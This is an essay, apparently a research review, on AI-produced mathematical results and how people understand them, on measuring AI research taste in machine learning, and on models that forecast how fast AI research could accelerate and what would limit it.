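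An idea can therefore be easy to learn even if hardly anyone finds it. But the experiment exaggerates the programs' advantage, because they practised on 1,000 networks while people practised on six. Brinkmann and colleagues also designed the task around people's reluctance to accept losses. A larger crowd would have been more likely to find the strategy. If one person in 600 finds it, a crowd of about 2,800 has a 99% chance of including someone who does, and that person can teach the others.

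### A short answer and a long one

With the Jacobian conjecture, mathematicians knew that the answer was right before they knew why. Alpöge announced Claude's counterexample on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that computer-checked versions appeared the same day. The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

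- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so no other map can undo this one. At the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A longer calculation shows that the map multiplies volumes by −2 everywhere. The minus sign means that it also reverses orientation, like a mirror.

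The volume factor of the counterexample map could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, but every one of them is zero. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) wrote that this looked like "a massive miracle". A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three of the map's formulas, so Tao thought brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. Finding a counterexample may therefore take more than guesswork, even when a computer can check it in seconds.

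Other people had already explained the map geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation to rely on less specialised mathematics and fewer surprising coincidences, though a few remained. He replaced the condition on volumes with an equivalent one, that the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. He also replaced ordinary three-dimensional space with a curved version of it inside five-dimensional space, which let him build the map more naturally. Tao published his explanation the day after the announcement, although mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture since 1939.

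The invariant subspace problem also has a short answer. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that in December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which Claude constructs a transformation that does not.

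A specialist can work through five pages line by line, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has 166 pages (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*). Even the shortened Riemann proof is far longer than five pages.

### An expert who couldn't follow the proof

Even a seven-page proof can be hard for an expert to understand. In the blog post *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes a problem they posed in 2015 after failing to solve it. Their colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it try to prove the problem is *NP-hard*, which roughly means that it probably has no fast algorithm. The model produced a proof on the first try, after nearly an hour. The computer scientist worked in this area but couldn't see the intuition behind the proof or keep its notation in mind.

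They decided it would be easier to prove the result themselves. Their proof took a long time to find, but it is only two pages long and proves a slightly stronger result. Knowing the answer helped, and the AI proof gave them a reason to try again and perhaps some intuition.

This was an informal version of the test in which specialists get a hint about a problem that AI has solved. An expert who had failed earlier succeeded after learning which way the answer went, so the idea was probably within the expert's ability. The expert's success is much weaker evidence that anyone would have found the idea without the hint. The author isn't sure how hard other people had tried, and the model also failed to solve a second problem from 2015.

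The AI proof was also much more complicated than it needed to be, as was the first version of the Riemann proof. Even if nobody can follow an AI's first proof of a theorem, people may be able to follow a simpler one.

Li and colleagues looked for differences in style that might explain why AI proofs are hard to read. They asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what came earlier in the book, and compared the proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. To measure how similar two proofs are, they divided the number of earlier results that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites four results, another cites six and they share three, the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. When the same model proved a proposition more than once, its proofs had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 between AI and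 human proofs.

About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of the human ones. The models often rebuilt an argument from the foundations where Euclid cited a later theorem. Their proofs averaged between 375 and 702 words, depending on the model, compared with 314 in Heath's translation. A reader could easily lose the main idea among so many small steps, although Li and colleagues didn't test this on readers.

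The models' proofs differed from Euclid's mostly in their level of detail. In three runs with Claude Opus 4.6, about 68% of the proofs followed Euclid's route in finer or coarser steps, and 27% took a different route. Different routes were much more common for propositions with long human proofs. Newer models didn't consistently move further from Euclid, since Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route for 7% of the propositions and GPT-6 Astra for 35%. The instructions may also explain part of the gap in citations, because they told the models to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many basic steps unstated.

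### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) distinguishes generating a proof from verifying, explaining and digesting it. Mathematicians have digested a proof when they accept it and use its ideas in their own work. In the last and slowest stage, the result enters the standard theory of its field, often with a better proof than the original. AI has sped up generating and verifying proofs much more than digesting them. Tao expects "proof indigestion" unless mathematicians change how they work.

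He also thinks an AI proof can be too polished. Human authors who struggled with a step often leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. If the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, a proof can be pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument nobody understands is not yet a proof. In their view, a proof should let mathematicians check a result for themselves and share the ideas that make it true. People who accept an argument that only a computer can follow have to trust the computer.

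People can use a machine-checked result without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers, but its answers were guaranteed only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge and Claude have now proved the hypothesis, so anyone can rely on the test without reading the proof. Somebody still has to understand the theorem's statement, because Lean can check that the proof establishes the statement as coded, but not that the coded statement matches what mathematicians meant.

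This is partly a disagreement about the word "proof", since De Toffoli and Duede could deny that the Lean code is a proof and still accept that the theorem is true. Understanding the argument matters more when people want to find the next idea, because someone who knows only that a theorem is true can use its conclusion but not its method. Alpöge, for example, could build on one of OpenAI's papers only because he understood its argument. AI models also benefit from people's work to understand proofs. Tao points out that they learned from theories that people had spent centuries rebuilding and simplifying, so if mathematicians stop doing this work, future models may have worse material to learn from.

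## How much does research taste matter in machine learning?

Research taste may matter more in machine learning than in fields where testing an idea takes few resources. An AI model can try thousands of approaches to a mathematical problem using little compute beyond its own reasoning, and Lean can check the results. In machine learning, the only way to find out whether a new training method works is usually to train a model with it, and a lab has enough chips to train only a limited number of models.

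Suppose a lab's chips can run 100 large experiments a year, and ten of them lead to improvements. Researchers who pick experiments twice as well would get 20 improvements, as many as the lab would get by doubling its chips. At $1 million per experiment, their better taste is worth $100 million a year in computing power. Hiring twice as many equally good researchers would still produce about ten improvements, because the lab could still run only 100 experiments. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a similar example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. If the lab adds more very good researchers, it still gets insights from only two.

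A lab with more researchers has more ideas to choose from, which helps if somebody can tell which ones are good. Small experiments use little computing power, and the main constraint is often the time it takes to write the code. Taste should matter most for large experiments, especially with methods that work only at large scale.

### What researchers say and what labs pay

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, surveyed researchers at AI labs about how much a lab would gain from having better researchers. Their answers imply that if all of a lab's researchers were as good as its best, it would progress about 2.5 times as fast as it does now, and about 6.25 times as fast as it would if they were all as good as its median researcher. These figures imply that the lab is already about 2.5 times as fast as it would be with only median researchers, so its best people must contribute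 far more than their share of the headcount.

In 2024 Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about adding labour instead. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes an imaginary company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make progress only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still take time to run. The survey's figure of 6.25 is near the middle of that range. If both sets of guesses are right, turning median researchers into top ones is worth roughly as much as multiplying their labour by 900. But both sets are about hypothetical companies, and Forethought found its five interviewees through its own contacts.

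The five disagreed about how much anyone could gain by choosing experiments better. One said that many people already choose well, and that random variation in results limits how much better they could get. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few experiments producing most of the progress. If one experiment in a hundred produces half of a year's progress, a lab that fails to pick it loses far more than a lab that wastes a few runs.

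Differences in pay suggest even larger differences between researchers. Epoch AI estimates that superstars at the leading labs earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered pay packages worth $100 million to researchers at OpenAI.

These sums are a poor measure of ability, because a slightly better researcher can be worth much more to a large company. If a researcher's work makes a product 1% better and that raises $10 billion of revenue by 1%, the work is worth $100 million. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the *superstar effect*. Epoch AI adds that labs see themselves in a race, where even a small lead could be valuable. It also says that top researchers often manage teams and know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run.

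The high pay of star researchers is better evidence that having more researchers can't easily replace having better ones. If two ordinary researchers could do the work of one star, a lab would hire the two for a fraction of the price. But the lab may be paying partly for the star's knowledge of a rival's secrets, which isn't evidence of taste.

### Can AI models predict which ideas will work?

One way to test an AI model's research taste is to ask it about ideas that people have already tried. TastyBench (2025) used 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models, ranked by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. Models read a description of each paper's core idea, without its results, and chose between pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted the ranking about equally badly, and giving them longer summaries of the methods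 barely improved their predictions.

Even when Gemini was given the papers' full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the actual ranking by citation speed. But citation speed also depends on fashion and the researchers' fame, so a model with good taste could still do badly on this test.

Models do better at predicting which idea will get better results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4.1, trained on thousands of past comparisons and able to search for papers, picked the better of two ideas about language processing 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system beat 25 human experts by a wide margin. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time.

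Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 changes to machine learning programs. Models had proposed the changes to programs for eight contests, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs, and the five models predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, which means that its predictions captured about half of the variation in outcomes. It correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time.

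These results allow a rough estimate of how many more ideas a model with worse taste needs. If outcomes and predictions follow bell curves, the idea that a model ranks first achieves on average √R² of the gain from the best idea available. The last column shows how many ideas each model would need to choose from to do as well as Opus 5.5 choosing from ten:

| Model | R² | Share of the best idea's gain | Ideas needed to match Opus 5.5 with ten |
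|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | about 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | about 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | about 110 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | about 400 |

The number of ideas rises steeply because the best of 400 ideas is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. A lab with poor taste would therefore get little from many extra proposals. The gap between models may be different in practice, though. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the changes make the score worse, to get a wider range of outcomes, and choosing among ideas that are all meant to help is probably harder.

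Some research has no score to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the judgement of experienced AI safety researchers, who compared research proposals. At first they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that people felt strongly about. On the final set of 92 pairs, which also excluded close calls, the researchers agreed with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. If experts disagree this much about which proposals are good, what one researcher considers good taste may seem mistaken to another.

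### Choosing the next experiment

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes predicting results from deciding what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of the latter. Anthropic found 129 moments in its own researchers' sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only what had happened up to then, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

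The test favours the models because it includes only moments when people chose badly. Anthropic also tested them on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time. If one choice in five is bad, a model with these success rates would beat the researcher on about 29% of all choices. A lab would gain more if it could consult the model only on the bad choices, but Anthropic identified those with hindsight.

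In *rTaste*, six models each read seven recent papers and proposed their own experiments in sets of five, ranking each set before anyone ran the experiments. Of 415 proposals, AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models' favourites matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but there was no clear evidence that a model's ranking was better than taking the first experiment it wrote down.

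The models also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment to check the same argument, whether they worked alone or as a team. Adding more copies, or even different models, would have produced more duplicates of that experiment.

*TasteVal* comes closest to measuring how much more research taste can get out of a fixed supply of chips. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always writes the code. There are eight machine learning tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and models are compared with the best human attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

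Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4's was 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. This may not mean that AI taste has taken off, because the models' final scores, measured against the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. The multiplier can grow faster than the scores because scores usually rise more and more slowly during an attempt. If an expert spent the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a model that is only slightly better could reach the same score in half the time.

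*TasteVal* also gives the models a problem and a quick, reliable score. When it hid how it would score four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 AI solutions that *TasteVal* examined contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human solutions. The benchmark therefore measures skill at combining and adapting known methods, and may be a poor guide to who would invent a new one.

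How much that omission matters depends on where AI progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that labs make most of their progress by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may describe most weeks at a lab, but much of the later work was possible only because someone had invented the transformer. Judging the invention by how labs spend most of their time therefore understates its value.

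### How forecasts turn taste into speed

The AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, makes taste central to its later forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats it as the value a lab gets from each experiment. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which the lab can run experiments, which depends on its chips and coding labour:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X

Here S is software efficiency, T is taste, X is the rate of experiments, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Because T multiplies the whole expression, doubling taste doubles the speed of progress. Doubling coding labour does much less, because the model applies a parallelisation penalty of about 0.5 to labour before combining it with computing power.

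In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and someone in the top 1 in 1,000 has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5. A survey of 12 people gave some support for using the same multiplier throughout the human range, but there are no data to check it against beyond that range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have a taste of about 45, before the model applies its upper limit on taste.

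In the model, a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, and AI systems replace the researchers they surpass. Using an average probably undervalues the best researchers. In a lab of 1,000 median researchers, replacing one with someone whose taste is 3.7 times the median raises the average by only 0.27%, but that person may choose the direction for everyone else. The *AI 2027* survey also suggests that the best researchers matter more than their effect on the average implies.

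Better software makes AI models more capable. This improves their research taste, which helps them improve the software further. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one take 1.4 times as much research. If each doubling also makes the models' taste 1.5 times as good, each takes about 7% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If taste becomes only 1.3 times as good, each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last.

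The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a *taste-only singularity* because it needs no extra chips or coding labour. It happened in 38% of the model's simulations in December 2025. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before.

By autumn 2026 the figure was 51%. When *TasteVal* put its own estimate of how fast taste is improving into the model, the figure rose to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. *TasteVal* calls this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research at a leading lab as it does on a single chip. Still, the large change shows how much these forecasts depend on the rate at which taste improves, which researchers have only just begun to measure.

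Tom Davidson of Forethought converts ability into speed differently, starting from *effective training compute*, the computing power needed to train an equally capable model using today's methods. His estimates imply that a tenfold increase makes AI researchers good enough to speed up progress about fourfold. When he recalculated this from the *AI 2027* survey and another forecaster's estimate of the computing power needed to move from a weaker human expert to a stronger one, the speedup was 2.2-fold. After three tenfold increases, progress would be 64 times as fast on the first estimate and 11 times as fast on the second.

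Davidson then converts the extra speed into an equivalent number of parallel researchers. He accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, but his method only requires that each small improvement in researchers be equivalent to some increase in their number. For example, suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation better speeds up progress 1.5 times, as much as tripling the number of researchers would. Six such improvements make progress about 11 times as fast, which the model treats as equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers. That many ordinary researchers might never produce the same ideas, but the predicted speed could still be right if each improvement helps as much as the last.

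That assumption could be too cautious above the human range. Ordinary researchers have already looked hard for the ideas within their reach, but the first researcher at a new level of ability may easily find many ideas that nobody else could have found. Davidson suggests looking for this effect among people by checking whether the best researcher leads the tenth best by more than the usual trend predicts.

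### Can taste run ahead of experiments?

One objection to these forecasts is that taste comes from experience. A researcher learns which changes to a training method are worth trying by trying many of them and seeing which expectations turn out wrong. Taste also goes out of date, because intuitions about last year's models may not hold for this year's. In the AI Futures model, however, an AI's taste depends on its effective training compute, with no separate term for its research experience.

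Better research taste makes a lab's old experience obsolete after fewer experiments, so the lab has less new experience to replace it. Suppose a lab needs 10,000 experiments to make its software ten times as efficient, by which point most of its old intuitions no longer apply. If its taste were ten times as good, it would need only 1,000. Its AI researchers would then have a tenth as much experience of the latest methods, and would have to learn ten times as much from each experiment to keep their taste at the same level.

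AI systems can study records of other people's experiments, and training on past results seems to help them judge new ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas for such training, where it was known which idea in each pair did better. Copies of a model can also pool their experience. But a lab can gain from the existing records only once, and they contain little about methods that nobody has tried.

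Thinking for longer can also make up for some missing experience. In Bansal and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. In *TasteVal*, making Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran raised its multiplier by an estimated 38%, though the result is also consistent with no gain.

Some experiments become unnecessary once a model can predict their results. *TasteVal* tested this on 1,173 experiments by giving models the task and the earlier scores from the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by late 2030. That would save a lot of computing power on routine experiments, but the experiments tested were mostly variations on known methods. Models are least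 able to predict the results of really new methods, so they still have to run those experiments.

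## What could superhuman AI researchers discover about AI, and what would limit them?

A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI system better than the best human researchers at every part of research, including choosing what to try. Nobody can list the methods such a system would invent, but we can look at what kept people from finding earlier ideas sooner, how much those ideas helped once found, and which parts of research better ideas can't speed up.

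### What keeps ideas hidden

Some ideas stay hidden because they combine tools that few people use together, even if the tools come from related subjects. *3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. *All-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists tried for decades to lower either exponent, and most came to believe it was impossible. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a draft from two years earlier that could give little reason for this belief except that many people had tried and failed.

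In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both beliefs with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered. Earlier work had shown how to turn either problem into multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one, where only some entries of the product are needed. Computing those entries one at a time is too slow, and so is computing the whole product. Claude took Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for computing the whole product and removed the operations that served only unneeded entries. This fails with most fast methods, but it works with Coppersmith's because the algebraic identity behind that method is simple enough.

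Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried the same approach, without success, using a better-known method from 1990. One of Vassilevska Williams's students wrote up further attempts in unpublished notes in 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave these notes to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, together with Coppersmith's paper and a paper of related conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures on its only run, in under half an hour. A second prompt produced an algorithm that refutes both beliefs when combined with known results. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its tries.

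This is close to the test suggested earlier, in which a lab gives hints to a model that has failed on a problem. The public models could carry out the idea when given the notes, while the internal model apparently found it without them. But three tries are few, since a model with a one-in-five chance of success would fail all three about half the time. Vassilevska Williams also knew by then which old paper to attach. She thinks people would have found the result if they had spent more time trying other methods.

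Ideas can also be hard to find because the arguments for them are long or intricate. In October OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She said the model's proof centred on a new and bizarre code, built by a "crazy recursive construction", and she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

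A long argument might lead a researcher to several changes that help only in combination. Suppose a lab is considering 50 changes to its training method. Five of them would together produce a large improvement, but each makes the results slightly worse on its own. A lab that tests one change at a time will reject all five. There are about 2.1 million sets of five, far too many to train a large model with each. A researcher who could work out why those five help in combination might need only one experiment.

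Theory can sometimes replace large experiments. A neural network's learning rate sets how much each training step changes the network. The best rate usually depends on the network's size, so finding it for a large model takes a lot of computing power. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used a mathematical analysis of very wide networks to work out how to scale a network so that the best settings stay nearly the same as it grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much computing power as the large training run. A superhuman researcher might find similar theories for decisions that labs now make by trial and error, such as which data to train on.

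Researchers can also use theory to learn when to stop looking for a better method. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and computer scientists had spent over half a century looking for the lowest possible ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that in November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2. Without the proof, people could have spent decades looking for faster methods that don't exist.

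### Learning from less data

The human brain is the best evidence that much better ways of learning exist. By age 13, a child has typically come across fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens, or more than 100,000 times as many words.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Llama has learned far more facts than any 13-year-old. But a model trained on only 100 million words learns much of English grammar and still can't reason like a 13-year-old, so the extra facts don't explain the whole gap.

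Another objection is that children learn from more than words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. However, much of this visual data is repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason well.

Evolution might also have done most of the learning in advance. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes of information. That is far too little to specify the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so most of what an adult knows can't be in the genome. But it is plenty of room for a very good learning method and some useful assumptions about the world. If the genome does contain such a method, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it.

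The brain may also make up for scarce data with more computation. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match what the brain does. Over 13 years, that is about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each word. Llama's training used about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token, so on this estimate the brain does over a thousand times as much computation per word. Its total is still about a hundred times lower than Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, though, and at 10¹⁷ operations a second the two totals would be about equal. The evidence that the brain needs less data is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it needs less computation.

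None of this shows how hard it would be to find a learning method as good as the brain's. Neuroscientists have studied brains for over a century without working out the brain's method, which suggests that finding it is hard. But ordinary researchers might still find it, or an equally good method that works differently.

### A few large gains and many small ones

If a few ideas account for most progress, a researcher who is slightly more likely to find one of them could be very valuable. According to a much-cited estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, better algorithms let a lab in 2023 train a language model as good as one from 2012 with about 1/22,000 of the computing power.

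Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They trained small models with and without important innovations from the period, and found that these innovations together explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they hadn't tested but other papers had measured, added less than another factor of ten.

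Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a new design is twice as efficient in a small test and that its advantage grows in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.2. With a million times as much computing power, it would be about 32 times as efficient. In the small test, it would look no better than a trick that doubles efficiency at every size. Including gains that grow with computing power, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the transformer.

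These figures are rough. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the 22,000 may be about ten times too high, because labs with more computing power also tended to have better algorithms. The gain also depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues found that combining several improvements can achieve less than the product of their separate gains. This might be partly because researchers usually keep changes that work on their own, so they would be less likely to find changes that help only in combination.

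Some gains were much larger than others, but the largest didn't necessarily require exceptional ability. Researchers had been adding attention, the transformer's main mechanism, to older networks since 2014. The transformer kept attention and dropped the part of those networks that read one word at a time. This was an excellent idea, but probably more than a few people in the world could have had it.

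### Deep ideas with small payoffs

An idea can also be very hard to find and save almost no time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper lowered the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. If nothing else about the running time changed, 3SUM would take half as long only once the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and shortest paths only once the network had about 10⁶⁰² points, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

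The gain from OpenAI's October result on the Fourier transform was even smaller. This transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into waves of different frequencies. The standard method, which dates from the 1960s, takes about n log n steps for a signal of n measurements. The new method raises the logarithm to a power that Aaronson gives as about 0.9999999999999. For a million measurements, it would save less than a hundred-thousandth of a step.

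He accepts that such results have no direct practical use that he knows of, but thinks this misses the point, because people who understand the new ideas can put them to other uses. The later improvements partly support him. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for running times, listed much better versions of several October results within a week. The table shows how much faster each method would be than the best one before October for n = 1 million, if only the exponents changed:

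| Problem | Before October | First October result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 (1% faster) | n^1.962 (1.7 times as fast) |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) (no noticeable gain) | about n (log n)^½ (4.5 times as fast) |
| Integer multiplication | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) (no noticeable gain) | n (log n)^0.9985 (0.5% faster) |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371 | n^2.25 (5 times as fast) | OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent |

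Vitalik Buterin points out in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most of AI's new algorithms are "galactic", meaning their large constant factors make them slower than existing methods on any input anyone could use. For example, a method that takes a trillion times n^2.25 steps eventually beats one that takes n^2.371, but it is useless for a table with a million rows.

People also find deep results with tiny practical gains. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where the aim is to find the shortest tour of a set of places. A method from 1976 guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved the guarantee to 1.5 − 1/10³⁶. The improvement has no practical use, but it shows that 1.5 isn't the limit.

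According to the records listed in the same post, researchers and Google DeepMind's AI-based optimiser lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication by only about 0.005 between 1990 and August 2026. OpenAI's October result then lowered it by 0.12, about 25 times as much. This is a good example of one idea achieving more than decades of small improvements. But it may not make AI training cheaper, because AI chips use the ordinary n³ method, which suits their hardware well.

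A deep idea can still have a large effect by connecting many problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that researchers had shown that dozens of problems are at least as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths by converting one problem into another. Each conversion is also an algorithm, so their new method led to faster algorithms for many other problems, including one that biologists use to compare RNA molecules. The depth of an idea is therefore a poor guide to how much it would speed up AI research.

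### The marginal returns to intelligence

Even ideas with large payoffs may not speed up the rest of research. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested discussing both the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is very high.

Benjamin Jones modeled this question. He divides research into tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code or running an experiment. Machines, including AI, do a share γ of the tasks, and people do the rest. The rate of progress depends on a kind of average of the output on every task, and the parameter θ sets how strongly the weakest tasks limit progress. When θ = 1, it is the ordinary average, so brilliant work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest values. As θ falls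 further, progress depends increasingly on the worst task.

A lab divides a fixed budget D between people and machines in the best possible way. If b stands for θ/(θ − 1), which is ½ when θ = −1, Jones's equation (8) for the growth rate is

growth = constant × D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

Here μ/M is what it costs a machine to do one unit of work, and w/H is what it costs a person. Suppose that the two costs are equal at first. The expression in square brackets is then just (w/H)^b. If the AI becomes unlimitedly good at its tasks, M grows without limit and the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves (1 − γ)(w/H)^b. Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of at most

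(1 − γ)^(−1/b) = (1 − γ)^(−(θ − 1)/θ)

With θ = −1, the limit is 1/(1 − γ)², which is 4 if AI does half of the tasks and 100 if it does nine tenths.

The square comes from two effects that multiply. When half of the tasks become free, the harmonic mean doubles because only the other half still limit it. The lab can also move all its money to the remaining half, which doubles the output on each of those tasks. Progress is therefore four times as fast.

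In a software intelligence explosion, a lab has a fixed stock of chips, so it can't spend its savings on more of them. If chips are what limits the remaining tasks, only the first doubling happens. The last column of this table shows the limit in that case, which is the same as Amdahl's law gives for a job with steps that workers can't share:

| Share of tasks AI does | Limit if θ = −½ | Limit if θ = −1 | Limit if θ = −1 and the lab can't move resources |
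|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| All | none | none | none |

The limit disappears when AI does every task, including running experiments. Even if a superhuman researcher did all the thinking, the lab would still have to wait for its chips to finish training a model.

Jones starts his own examples from a more realistic point, where people account for two thirds of research spending and machines for one third. With θ = −1, unlimited ability on the tasks that machines already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, progress would be at most 4 times as fast, and if it took over nine tenths, at most 225 times. He concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at a few of them.

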